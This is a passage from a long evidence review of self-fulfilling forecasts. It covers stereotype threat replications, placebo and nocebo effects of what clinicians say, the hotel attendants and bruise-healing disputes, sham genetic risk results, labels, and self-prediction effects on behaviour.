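None of these replications tested Steele and Aronson's original claim about Black students. Stricker and Ward came closer when they moved the experiment into real testing sessions, where some candidates answered questions about their sex or ethnicity before the test and others afterwards. Flore and colleagues list this work among the experiments that found no significant effect. According to *Hidden Figures*, Replication Index's 2017 critical review of the field, the journal article reporting two of the studies had been cited only 52 times.

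Alston, Darity and colleagues gave students at a historically Black university in Texas 18 verbal questions from the Graduate Record Examination, which Steele and Aronson also took their questions from. Reminding the students of their race made no significant difference to their scores, whether the experimenter was a White man or a Black woman. The setting may have protected them, because they had many Black lecturers and saw Black students succeed every day. The result therefore does not show what would happen at a university like Stanford, where Black students are a small minority.

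In a meta-analysis of 212 experiments, Shewach and colleagues estimated how much of the effect would remain in a real exam. In many laboratory studies, the experimenter tells women just before a test that women do badly on it, which would be inappropriate in a real exam. The researchers therefore separately analysed the experiments whose conditions could plausibly occur in real testing. In these, the average effect was −0.14, or about two points on an IQ-type scale, and there were signs that publication bias had inflated even that. The figure falls just inside the range that Stoevenbelt and colleagues could not rule out.

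Shewach said in PsyPost's *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat range from negligible to small* that the results do not call the existence of stereotype threat into question, and that it may still affect some individuals. The results concern average effects on high-stakes tests of cognitive ability. Even for those tests the evidence is limited, because fewer than 10% of the studies gave participants any real incentive to do well. A medical school applicant may worry more about a stereotype than a laboratory volunteer does, or may be better at ignoring it, and studies with nothing at stake can't show which.

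### Murphy's defence

In early 2026, a newsletter republished an essay by the psychologist Michael Inzlicht under the title "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat". Inzlicht had built part of his reputation on stereotype threat but had since concluded that its effect on performance was not real. He also wrote that many researchers, himself included, had used methods that were "borderline dishonest" in hindsight, such as analysing data in several ways until a result was statistically significant. Mary Murphy, who took her doctorate under Steele and has studied the subject for more than 20 years, replied the same day with four main arguments in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

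Murphy first distinguishes stereotype threat from underperformance. The threat is the worry that others will judge you by a stereotype. It can lower test scores, but on an easy test it may raise them. Murphy cites a new paper she co-wrote in *Science Advances*, with nine studies and more than 8,500 participants. It offers a standard way to measure such worries and reports them in nearly every group, including groups defined by age, weight, religion and politics. She thinks the experience matters in its own right because it affects, for example, whether women go into science and whether people of different races talk to each other.

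Murphy also argues that many failed replications did not meet the conditions under which the theory predicts lower scores. The situation has to make people worry about the stereotype. The test has to push them to the limit of their ability, and it has to matter, either for their future or for how they and others see their group. Checking these conditions takes careful pilot work, which she says many researchers have skipped.

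Her third argument is that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, and that their effect on women's scores has shrunk with them. A registered meta-analysis, accepted for publication when she wrote, suggests both changes. She partly credits stereotype threat research for leading schools and families to challenge the stereotypes, so methods from the 1990s may no longer provoke much worry. The meta-analysis found no such decline for race, where the effects seem to persist.

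Finally, Murphy cites programmes that help students see a stigmatised identity as a source of strength and have improved their motivation and results. A psychologist who helped to develop the theory gives this evidence even more weight in a comment below Murphy's post. Steele's first article on the idea, in 1992, was about Black students' grades and drop-out rates, not test scores. Steele predicted that schools which visibly valued Black students would raise their achievement, so on this view the programmes test one of the theory's original predictions.

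Murphy accepts that early studies were too small. She regards a failed replication as a reason to investigate further, and not as a verdict.

### Has the claim changed?

Critics replied that this defence abandons the claim that made stereotype threat famous. Inzlicht (2026), in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, asked when the subject had changed from gaps in test scores to "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". Another critic, commenting on Murphy's post, quoted Steele and Aronson's definition and argued that it requires people to actually confirm the stereotype by performing badly. The critic wrote that anyone who wants to study the worry alone should give it a new name.

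Murphy is right about the wording. Steele and Aronson defined the threat as being *at risk* of confirming a stereotype, and a person can be at risk without being harmed. But their "principal hypothesis" was that the threat interferes with intellectual performance, and their paper's title mentions test performance. Worry about confirming a stereotype can be real and common even if that hypothesis is false, so a survey of 8,500 people's worries can't show that the hypothesis is true.

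Her argument about conditions is stronger in principle than in practice. Nobody should expect a threat effect on a trivial test, but Steele and Aronson's participants were laboratory volunteers, paid $10 for the hour in the first experiment, with no more at stake than the students in the replication. If the original experiments met the conditions because the students' pride was at stake, it is hard to see why the replication did not, since it closely copied a later experiment and had help from one of that experiment's creators. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* (2026), a commentary on the replication, argues that the theory has to specify in advance when a stereotype will impair performance. Otherwise, any null result can count as a failure to meet the conditions.

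The replication faces one specific objection of this kind. The psychologist who commented in Murphy's support, and who had reviewed the report and recommended publishing it, says Schmader argued beforehand for recruiting participants the way the original study did. A preregistered reanalysis that follows the original sampling reportedly makes the result much less clear. Until that reanalysis can be examined, it is a reason to be slightly less confident in the null result, though a weaker one because research in the Dutch schools also produced a null result.

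The explanation that stereotypes have weakened is harder to assess. Inzlicht doubts that it explains much, and cites research suggesting that the belief in boys' superiority at mathematics was never very strong and has changed little in recent decades. Better methods could also have shrunk the effect. Booth (2025), in *An investigation of stereotype threat as an insight into the replication crisis*, examined studies of women's mathematics scores from 2001 to 2023 and found that samples grew and more researchers shared their data, although most other methods did not improve. Larger samples would reduce the published effect even if nobody's beliefs had changed. The persistence of the race effect supports Murphy's explanation only if studies of race improved in the same way over the same period.

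The evidence from schools and workplaces has a different weakness, which is that it does not isolate the effect of stereotypes. The Russian commentary on the replication cites a study in which women who agreed that men are better at physics scored 0.69 standard deviations lower on a test at the start of a physics course than women who disagreed. It also cites a meta-analysis in which employees who felt more stereotype threat performed worse at work, with a correlation of −0.35. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, and a woman who finds physics hard may be more likely to accept the stereotype. The programmes that Murphy cites do intervene, and some may well help students. But they can also help by making students feel welcome or giving them better support, so their success does not prove that worry about a stereotype had been lowering scores.

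### The large study of Black students

The best test of the original claim is under way. *PSA005*, run by a network of psychology laboratories called the Psychological Science Accelerator, planned to recruit 2,700 Black students at 27 American sites. Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a proper test of the theory, so the project compares three procedures meant to increase the threat with three meant to reduce it. Its adaptive design uses results as they accumulate to find the combination of procedures that gives the strongest evidence of underperformance. This should make it harder for either side to blame the outcome on the choice of method.

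The project published its plan in 2019. In December 2024 its organisers said they were working on final analyses and robustness checks, and in early 2026 Murphy still described it as in progress. There were no results on the project's page as of June 2026. The critic who had quoted Steele and Aronson's definition offered a friendly bet that the average effect on performance would be below a correlation of 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2.

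## Placebo and nocebo responses to what a clinician says

Every day, clinicians predict what will happen to individual patients, whereas nobody in the stereotype threat experiments predicted how a particular student would do. Patients usually have good reason to believe these predictions. If a doctor says "this tablet will ease the pain by tonight" and the patient feels better because of that expectation, not because of the tablet's active ingredient, the improvement is a placebo effect. A nocebo effect occurs when someone feels worse because they expected to.

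### Words and experience

Words alone can change how much something hurts. Camerone, Tosi and Romano (2025), in *The role of pain expectancy and its confidence in placebo hypoalgesia*, gave 60 students in Milan painful electric shocks of constant strength, then repeated the shocks while using a machine that did nothing. They told 20 students that the machine would reduce the pain, 20 that it would increase it, and 20 the truth. Compared with the students who knew the truth, the first group's pain fell by between 0.2 and 1.25 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the second group's rose by between 0.03 and 1.06 points.

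Experience can also create the effect, through conditioning. Researchers secretly turn down a painful stimulus whenever a sham treatment is on, so that the treatment seems to work, and later test whether it still reduces pain when the stimulus stays the same. Stein, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding*, cite a meta-analysis comparing conditioning with verbal suggestion for nocebo effects. Verbal suggestion had a moderate effect, larger than conditioning alone but smaller than both together.

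Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects in healthy individuals*, used both methods on 104 healthy volunteers. They told the volunteers that electrical stimulation of the arm could raise or lower sensitivity to pain, depending on its frequency, but the stimulation was a sham. During conditioning, they applied heat that volunteers would normally rate at about 60 out of 100. They secretly lowered the heat to a level rated about 40 when the "relief" setting was on, and raised it to a level rated about 80 for the "worsening" setting. They then tested every setting with the same moderate heat, that day and again a week later.

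| | Placebo effect (points out of 100) | *d* | Nocebo effect (points out of 100) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 4.2 | 0.38 | 11.3 | 1.46 |
| A week later | 4.6 | 0.61 | 8.9 | 1.09 |

These values of *d* are not comparable with those from classrooms. Every volunteer experienced every setting, so Kunkel and colleagues divided the average change by how much that change varied between people. This can make a modest shift look very large. The nocebo effect was still clearly stronger than the placebo effect on both days, partly because the volunteers had felt the increase in heat during conditioning more than the reduction, but the difference remained after adjustment for that.

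The volunteers' stated expectations did not explain the results well. After conditioning, they expected more relief than worsening, but the worsening was larger. The best predictor of the effect's size a week later was its size on the first day. A forecast therefore seems to have a stronger effect when the listener has already felt a similar one come true.

### Why a trial needs an untreated group

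People tend to see a doctor when they feel at their worst, so the improvement among patients taking a placebo in a drug trial combines any placebo effect with natural recovery and regression to the mean. To isolate the placebo effect, researchers need a group that receives neither the drug nor the placebo.

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010) collected 202 trials that compared placebo with no treatment for their Cochrane review, *Placebo Interventions for All Clinical Conditions*. On outcomes measured along a scale, patients given a placebo did better by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 when patients reported the outcome themselves and 0.13 when an observer did. For pain it was 0.28, though individual trials ranged from almost no effect to a large one.

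Even these modest figures may be too high, because patients may report what they think is expected of them, and the untreated patients know that they are getting nothing. But patients in placebo trials usually know that their treatment might be a dummy, so most of these trials tested a weaker prediction than a doctor's promise that a treatment will work.

Patients with asthma can feel much better after a placebo even when their breathing has barely improved. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler and colleagues (2011) gave 39 patients a real inhaler, a dummy inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment in turn. Patients reported about a 50% improvement with the real inhaler, 45% with the dummy inhaler and 21% with no treatment. But the amount of air they could blow out in one second rose by 20% with the real inhaler and by only about 7% with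 either the dummy or no treatment. A patient who trusted the feeling of relief could have gone without a drug they needed.

Some recent estimates lack an untreated comparison group. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators*, pooled 32 trials of apps and other digital treatments in which the control group used a sham version. Anxiety in the sham groups fell by *g* = 0.28 (*g* is *d* with a correction for small samples). This before-to-after change includes any recovery that would have happened without an app. Its size also depended on how anxious people were at the start, as regression to the mean would produce. The effect of expecting an app to help is therefore probably smaller than 0.28.

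Estimates for physical performance vary even more. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance* (Brietzke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 reviews of outcomes such as speed, power and endurance, and found average placebo effects from 0.09 to 0.93. The lowest figure came from 34 studies of healthy people, mostly testing supplements such as caffeine, and the highest came from three studies with 68 children in total. The reviews were of low to moderate quality. A figure nearer the bottom of the range is a safer guess for healthy adults, although another review of 32 sports studies put the effect at 0.36.

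### Side effects without the drug

The SAMSON trial tested whether expectation causes the side effects that lead many people to give up statins, which lower cholesterol. Wood, Howard and colleagues (2020) reported it in *N-of-1 Trial of a Statin, Placebo, or No Treatment to Assess Side Effects*. They recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of the next year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable.

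The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in months on the placebo and 16.3 in months on the statin. The placebo therefore raised the score by 7.4 points, about 90% of the 8.3-point rise on the statin. The symptoms were real, but on average the drug's chemistry caused very little of them. After the researchers showed participants their own results, half went back to taking statins.

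Participants knew when a bottle was empty, so the comparison with tablet-free months was not blind, and swallowing a tablet may also have reminded them to look for aches. All of them had already felt ill while taking statins, so the 90% does not apply to everyone on the drugs, and it does not rule out a true reaction in a few participants. The trial also did not test a clinician's warning by itself, because participants had both a reason to expect symptoms and an experience that seemed to confirm that expectation. The same combination produced the strongest nocebo effects in the laboratory.

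### Confident and competent clinicians

In *General Practice Consultations: Is There Any Point in Being Positive?* (1987), K. B. Thomas, an English family doctor, tested whether patients do better when a doctor confidently predicts recovery. Thomas saw 200 patients who had symptoms but no definite illness, and chose at random how to speak to each. Thomas gave some a firm diagnosis and told them they would be better in a few days. Others were told that the doctor could not be certain what was wrong. Within two weeks, 64% of the first group said they were better, compared with 39% of the second, an odds ratio of about 2.8. Giving patients a dummy tablet made almost no difference.

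This is one of the largest effects of a forecast in these experiments, but it should be discounted somewhat because Thomas conducted every consultation, knew the hypothesis, and relied on patients to report their own recovery. The study also had no neutral consultation, so the difference may come more from the uncertain version worrying patients than from the confident version helping them.

Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008), in *Components of Placebo Effect*, studied 262 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. After three weeks, 28% of those on a waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those who had sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner and 62% of those who had it from a warm, attentive and confident one. The warm practitioners also spent much longer talking to patients at the first visit, so the extra relief may have come from the attention.

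*Putting the 'Art' Into the 'Art of Medicine'*, a review of placebo research, describes a later experiment that varied the clinician's prediction and manner separately. In the experiment, published in *Harnessing the Placebo Effect* (2017), Howe, Goyer and Crum induced a mild allergic reaction in volunteers' skin and applied a sham cream. The clinician said the cream would either reduce or increase the reaction, while acting warm or cold and competent or incompetent. The prediction affected the skin reaction most when the clinician seemed both warm and competent, and had no effect when the clinician seemed cold and incompetent.

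That is direct evidence that a speaker's apparent authority changes the physical effect of the same prediction. But the experiment divided 164 people among eight combinations, or about 20 in each, and the clearest contrast changed warmth and competence together. The heat experiment provides weaker evidence. Kunkel and colleagues found that volunteers who rated the experimenter as more competent had larger nocebo effects on the first day, but the link was gone a week later, and nobody had varied the experimenter's competence. Competence probably matters, but no experiment gives a reliable estimate of how much.

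### The hotel attendants

Pain and itching change within minutes. A more ambitious claim is that belief alone can change the body over weeks. The best-known evidence for this is *Mind-Set Matters*, a 2007 study by Crum and Langer of 84 women who cleaned hotel rooms. Crum and Langer noted that the work easily met the US Surgeon General's exercise recommendations, yet two thirds of the women said they did not exercise regularly. The researchers told attendants at four hotels that their work was good exercise and listed the calories each task burned. They told attendants at three other hotels this only after the study was over. The table gives the averages at the start and four weeks later.

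| | Informed: start | Informed: 4 weeks | Control: start | Control: 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise they thought they got (0–10) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Weight (pounds) | 145.5 | 143.7 | 146.9 | 146.7 |
| Body fat (%) | 34.8 | 34.3 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 129.6 | 119.9 | 128.9 | 127.3 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 79.6 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 75.0 |

The informed group improved significantly more on every measure here except diastolic pressure. Its eight-point advantage in systolic pressure is roughly what a standard dose of one blood pressure drug achieves. Irving Kirsch, a leading placebo researcher, told Science News in *Mind over Muscle* that the data were "compelling and surprising", but that it was unclear how a change of mind would lead to these health changes.

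The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* points out that the researchers randomised hotels, not individuals. They had a good reason, since colleagues would have talked to each other, but any other difference between the hotels that month could have produced the result. Chance is also a more serious possibility than the number of women suggests. Seven hotels can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in only 35 ways, so even if every informed hotel had outdone every control hotel, luck would produce that at least one time in 35. The informed women were eight years younger on average, which Crum and Langer adjusted for, and the body fat analysis included only about 52 of the 84 women.

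It is also doubtful that only the women's beliefs changed. The hotels' managers confirmed that workloads had stayed the same, and the women reported no extra exercise outside work and no change in diet. But nobody measured how vigorously they worked or what they ate. Losing 1.8 pounds of fat in four weeks takes a shortfall of roughly 225 calories a day, from eating less or moving more, though some of the loss could have been water. Someone who has just learned that 15 minutes of vacuuming burns 50 calories might well vacuum harder. Crum and Octavia Zahrt later suggested this as one possible explanation. It would still be an expectancy effect, but it would work through ordinary behaviour.

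### Attempts to repeat it

Nobody has reported an exact replication. The closest attempt is an honours thesis by Jessica Brown (2017), *The Placebo Effect and Exercise*, which randomised 68 people in Australia. Half learned that their housework and gardening counted as exercise, and half received information on a neutral topic. Four weeks later, the informed group's weight, body fat and blood pressure had not fallen significantly more than the other group's. However, both groups now thought they were getting more exercise, so the message had not created the difference in belief that the study needed. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the practical value of such messages than against the theory.

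Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, mention two other disappointing studies. One failed to change people's beliefs about their activity, and the other found no effect on the health of adolescents. Zahrt's team, which included Crum, then ran a better-controlled experiment with 162 adults who wore a smartwatch for five weeks. After a week without feedback, one group saw their true step count, a second saw it reduced by 40%, a third saw it inflated by 40%, and a fourth saw the true count and also learned about the power of mindsets. The watch recorded real steps throughout, so the researchers could check whether activity had changed.

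It had not, but people who saw reduced counts felt worse about themselves, ate less healthily, and had higher blood pressure and a faster heart rate than people who saw accurate counts. Inflated counts had little effect, so discouraging feedback did more than encouraging feedback, as in the heat experiment. Zahrt and colleagues describe their results as preliminary because they measured many outcomes with about 40 people per group and did not adjust for the number of tests. The higher blood pressure may have come from the change in diet rather than directly from belief.

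### Bruises and the clock

The hotel study became part of a wider dispute after *Physical healing as a function of perceived time* (Aungle and Langer, 2023) reported that bruises healed faster when people thought more time had passed. On each of three laboratory visits, volunteers received a mild bruise from a suction cup, then waited 28 minutes beside a timer that ran at half, normal or double speed. Raters who did not know the timer's speed judged photographs of the bruises on a ten-point scale, and saw more healing when the timer had run faster.

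Gelman and the psychologist Nicholas Brown (not the Brown who wrote the Australian thesis) replied in 2024 that the analysis was wrong and that the paper misdescribed earlier research. The statistical model treated the timer's effect as the same for everyone. If people vary in their response, many ratings of the same few people provide less evidence than this model implied. Aungle, Chen and Holmes accepted this correction in *Beyond Statistical Myopia* (2026). The corrected overall effect was 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.37, still about three standard errors from zero, but the difference between the slow and normal timers was no longer significant.

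Brown and Gelman (2026), in *This is the reason for external replication*, were not persuaded. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so after seeing the data they could have made reasonable-looking choices that happened to favour the hypothesis. Aungle and colleagues answered that a faculty committee had approved the plan and that the hypothesis was clear from the outset. That makes a change of hypothesis unlikely, but it leaves open some decisions about how to handle the data. Brown and Gelman also admitted that they had been wrong to suggest that different computer activities might have affected the bruises, because those activities took place after the healing had been measured.

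One of the earlier studies in dispute examined what doctors say to patients. Aungle and Langer had written that its patients "healed significantly faster" after a doctor reassured them about a skin prick. The disputed measure was how itchy people said they felt, and the result only just reached significance, at *p* = 0.05. Gelman and Brown had assumed that the volunteers rated the itching from memory, but Aungle and colleagues established that they rated it at the time. The study is therefore better than its critics thought, but a reduction in reported itching doesn't show that patients healed faster.

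In the hotel study, the women were asked about exercise because the researchers wanted to check that their beliefs had changed. Gelman and Brown mistakenly treated the rise in reported exercise as a sign that the women were more active. But they were right to point out later that the study cannot show that activity and diet stayed the same.

The deeper disagreement is about what ordinary placebo effects imply. Aungle and colleagues point to well-established biology, such as the brain releasing its own opioids when people expect pain relief, and dopamine when people with Parkinson's disease expect their symptoms to ease. Brown and Gelman reply that this is no more evidence that expectations affect healing than birds flying is evidence that pigs can. Their argument is stronger, because a pathway that dulls pain need not repair tissue. A commenter on Gelman's blog post *Mind-body healing* (2026)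 adds that 28 minutes is too short for much tissue repair, so the photographs more likely show changes in blood flow or fluid under the skin.

A newer trial measured the effect of a surgeon's prediction on an objective outcome over weeks. Aungle, Bross and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulating Temporal Expectations to Accelerate Healing After Cataract Surgery*, randomly assigned 141 patients to watch one of two videos, in which their own surgeon said that vision often noticeably improves within either 24 or 48 hours. The 24-hour group also answered daily questions about changes in their sight. Their vision improved slightly more at every check, but the largest difference was about a fifth of a line on an eye chart, and by three months it was less than a tenth. The two predictions were close together, so a bolder one might have had a larger effect.

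Aungle, Bross and colleagues put more weight on another analysis, in which patients who remembered the faster timetable and paid more attention to their recovery regained their sight sooner. Even with a one-sided test, the combined result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.061). The attention score was also based mostly on how much improvement patients said they had noticed since the day before. Patients whose eyes were healing quickly had more improvement to notice, so the score may simply have measured their recovery.

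## Personal predictions: genetic risk results, labels and forecasts of oneself

The surgeons in the cataract trial gave every patient in a group the same forecast. A genetic test result is about one person's own body, comes from a laboratory, and is hard for that person to check. It is the closest case so far to an advisor telling a particular person what to expect.

### A random result after a real test

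*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2018) examined whether a genetic risk result can bring about what it predicts. The researchers, who included Crum from the hotel study, tested volunteers' DNA and then told each volunteer, at random, that they had either a "high-risk" or a "protected" version of a gene linked to obesity. Because the researchers knew which version each person really had, they could compare the effect of the belief with the effect of the gene.

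The first experiment, with 116 people, used a gene called CREB1 and a treadmill test of exercise capacity. When they ran after hearing their genetic results, people who believed they were at high risk gave up sooner, found the running harder and did worse on measures of breathing than those who believed they were protected. The second experiment, with 107 people, used FTO, a gene linked to how full people feel after eating. After a meal, people who believed they were protected felt fuller and released more of a hormone that signals fullness than those who believed they were at high risk.

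On some of these measures, the random result made more difference than the real gene, which is not very surprising because a single common gene variant usually has only a small effect on a trait like endurance. The researchers aimed for about 20 people in each combination of three real versions of the gene and two reported ones. That gives about 60 people for each reported result but only about 40 for each real version, which is too few to measure a small genetic effect well.

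The sample size is also a problem for the main finding. In a simple comparison between two groups of 58, the observed difference must reach a *d* of about 0.37 to be significant, so a smaller true effect would be significant only if chance inflated it. Turnwald and colleagues also measured several outcomes each time, which made chance findings more likely. The direction of their results may well be right, but the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

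### Real results and everyday habits

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) pooled 18 trials in which people received real estimates of their risk based on DNA, and found little sign that the results made them behave more or less healthily. Many public health researchers had hoped that a smoker who learned that her genes put her at high risk of lung cancer would quit, making the prediction less likely to come true. Others had feared that she would become fatalistic and carry on smoking. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 or a *d* above 0 means that people who received a DNA result behaved more healthily than those who did not.

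| Behaviour | Trials | People | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Diet | 7 | 1,784 | *d* = 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | *d* = −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, although the effect on diet is close. Receiving genetic results did not make people more depressed or anxious. In some of the trials, the comparison group received an estimate based on something other than DNA, such as family history, so those trials tested only the added effect of the genetic information.

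An average like this could hide two opposite reactions. Turnwald's experiments compared bad news with good news, whereas these trials mainly compared people who had news of either kind with people who had none. If a high-risk result made people more careful and a low-risk result made them less careful, the two effects could cancel out. *The symptom discounting effect* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its first study used a sham saliva test to convince people that they had no genetic risk of alcohol use disorder, then tested whether they took its symptoms less seriously. But it measured how people judged symptoms, not how much they drank.

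In some of the trials, Hollands and colleagues could check whether opposite reactions to high-risk and reassuring results had cancelled out, by comparing the people who received each. Smokers with a high-risk result had slightly higher odds of quitting (an odds ratio of 1.26), and people with a high-risk result ate slightly better (*d* = 0.18), but both differences could easily be due to chance. Both also go against self-fulfilment, since the people with bad news did slightly more to avoid the disease. In an Alzheimer's disease trial of 162 people, those who learned that they carried a risk variant had 2.6 times the odds of reporting that they took medication to reduce their risk. This was the only statistically significant difference among several comparisons, so it is weak evidence.

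Later trials have mostly used polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many gene variants. *Effects of polygenic risk score communication on health outcomes*, a review of 27 trials up to March 2025, pooled results for 22 outcomes, including diet, exercise, weight, blood pressure and anxiety, and found no significant effect on any of them. The abstracts of 15 trials made favourable claims for the scores, but only five of those trials had a significant result to support them. On average, the scores did not significantly change how much risk people thought they faced. This may partly explain the lack of effect, as it did with teachers who already knew their pupils. Some people could also have become more worried and others less, which would not show in the average.

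Most of these trials relied on people's own reports of their diet and exercise, and Hollands and colleagues rated much of the evidence as low quality. However, inaccurate self-reports do not seem to be hiding a large effect on exercise. *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* describes a study that measured movement with accelerometers and found no change after people learned their clinical and genetic risk. The evidence on smoking is less conclusive, because the confidence interval includes both a fall of more than a third in the odds of quitting and a rise of about a third.

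Individual trials can still find changes in behaviour after people learn their genetic risk. In *Impact of recognition of genetic information related to BMI*, 65 of 100 young adults learned which variants they had of three genes linked to body weight. The 36 with high-risk results then ate more fat and fast food, which might suggest fatalism, but they also exercised more. The researchers randomly chose whom to inform, but who got a high-risk result depended on their genes, so the comparison between the high-risk group and everyone else was not fully randomised.

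### Can both findings be right?

Turnwald's findings are compatible with the null results from the trials because the situations differed. Turnwald's volunteers ran or ate soon after hearing their results, while the trials often measured behaviour months later. Running on the treadmill also reminded volunteers of their result when it mattered, but a smoker who lights a cigarette after breakfast may not be thinking about her genes. Giving up smoking also takes effort every day, unlike the hormone release in Turnwald's study, which required no decision.

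Nobody has tested these explanations against each other by changing one condition at a time. This would be difficult because researchers cannot ethically leave people believing a false result for months. But some evidence bears on them indirectly.

The most relevant study is a preregistered German experiment by Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*. They took cheek swabs from 76 healthy young adults and pretended to analyse them. They told one group that they had a high genetic risk of being very susceptible to stress, and that people with this profile released more stress hormones and had a greater rise in heart rate. They told a second group that their risk was low. A third group received the same good news about stress, but also bad news about diabetes. This let the researchers separate the effect of a specific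 prediction from that of bad news in general. Everyone then did a mock job interview and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17, in front of two judges who gave no encouragement.

This experiment met all three conditions that are supposed to explain Turnwald's results: the response came within minutes, the task was closely connected with the prediction, and people cannot simply decide to release less cortisol, the main stress hormone. The stressful task raised heart rate, blood pressure and cortisol, as intended, but it did not raise them more in people who believed they were susceptible to stress. That group had a higher average heart rate than the low-risk group, but the gap did not change over the session, so the feedback could not explain it.

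People's reported feelings did change. The high-risk group rated their concern about the result at 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.4 in the low-risk group and 1.9 in the diabetes group. They were also more restless than the low-risk group just after hearing the result (*d* = 0.69). After the interview, they were more restless than the diabetes group but not than the low-risk group, so this effect was not very consistent.

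Vogel and colleagues suggest that a single message had little effect on the body because people already have a good idea of how they handle stress. Their data fit this explanation. At the end, people who had received the high-risk stress result rated their belief in it at 3.0 out of 5 on average, while those who had received the diabetes result, which few healthy 22-year-olds could check against experience, rated theirs at 3.7. If this explanation is right, a forecast should have most influence where people know least about themselves. FTO and feelings of fullness may be such a case.

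The experiment had about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect on the body and does not refute Turnwald's findings. It is still the nearest thing to a replication, because no direct replication of either of Turnwald's experiments appears to have been published. Turnwald and colleagues describe the meal experiment as a conceptual replication of the treadmill experiment because both test the same general idea, but finding an effect on fullness can't confirm the effect on running.

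Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew they carried a risk variant for Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests than carriers who did not know. Those who knew had learned their results eight months before the tests. If the finding holds up, a delay of months does not necessarily remove the effect, provided that the task reminds people of their result. This makes the salience of the task a more promising explanation than the passage of time, though a single study is limited evidence.

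A personal result can also make another prediction more persuasive. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, volunteers gave saliva for a sham genetic test and had electrodes attached to their fingers for a sham skin test. For one group, the experimenter then turned the dials on a sham treatment machine to match their supposed results. This group had a larger placebo effect than the rest.

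### Labels: tidy pupils and likely voters

Telling people what kind of person they are also predicts what they will do. Calling a pupil tidy, for example, implies that the pupil will not drop litter. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tested the effect of such labels on American fifth-graders. One group was repeatedly told that they were neat and tidy, a second that they *should* be, and a third heard neither message. The first message was considerably more effective at preventing litter. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the data, shows that it was also more effective in a later test, several weeks after the study began. Younger pupils who were repeatedly told that they were good at mathematics also improved their scores more than pupils in the other groups.

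This experiment is better than a simple comparison with pupils who were told nothing, because the comparison group was told it should be tidy and so was also reminded about litter. But "you are tidy" is praise as well as a forecast, and it gives a child a reputation to keep up in front of classmates. The pupils also heard it repeatedly from people with authority over them, so a single remark from a stranger might do much less.

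Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch tested something closer to a single personal forecast. According to Generally Thinking's blog post *What happens when we label people?*, they surveyed people at home about a week before an election. The interviewer compared each person's answers with a fake profile of the average citizen, then told the person that they were either average or above average in likelihood of voting. People told they were above average went on to vote more often than people told they were average. The label appeared to be calculated from the person's own answers, much as a genetic result comes from their own saliva. Both labelling experiments are more than 45 years old, however, and a large registered replication of either would be stronger evidence than the original.

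A later, subtler version of the idea has not held up well. Two small field experiments suggested that asking people about being "a voter", rather than about whether they would "vote", raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points, according to *Do Subtle Linguistic Interventions Priming a Social Identity as a Voter* (2018). One had only 88 participants. Such a large effect from one noun would be very surprising, since campaigns spend heavily for much smaller gains, and a later field experiment cast doubt on whether the wording affects turnout at all. This is only weak evidence against Tybout and Yalch, because the noun made no prediction about anyone, but it is a reason for caution when small experiments find large effects on voting.

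### Asking people to predict themselves

People can also make the forecast themselves. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked some students whether they would volunteer for a charity if someone called, and later had the charity call them. Of the students who made a prediction, 31% agreed to help, compared with 4% of those who weren't asked for one. Making a prediction also cut the share of people who did something undesirable from 68% to 40%. The students had predicted that they would behave better than students normally did, which looked like vanity. Sherman called these errors "self-erasing", as *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (1988) explains, because making the prediction moved the students' behaviour towards it.

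This is now usually called the question-behaviour effect, because questions about intentions seem to work in a similar way. It shows how much people's own predictions can change their behaviour without any outside authority. An increase from 4% to 31% is an odds ratio of nearly 11, and no review has found an average effect anywhere near that large.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016), which shares several authors with that paper, is a larger review that pays closer attention to bias. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) included only randomised trials on health.

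| Review | What it pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests of intention or prediction questions | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of any questions about a behaviour | 0.14 |
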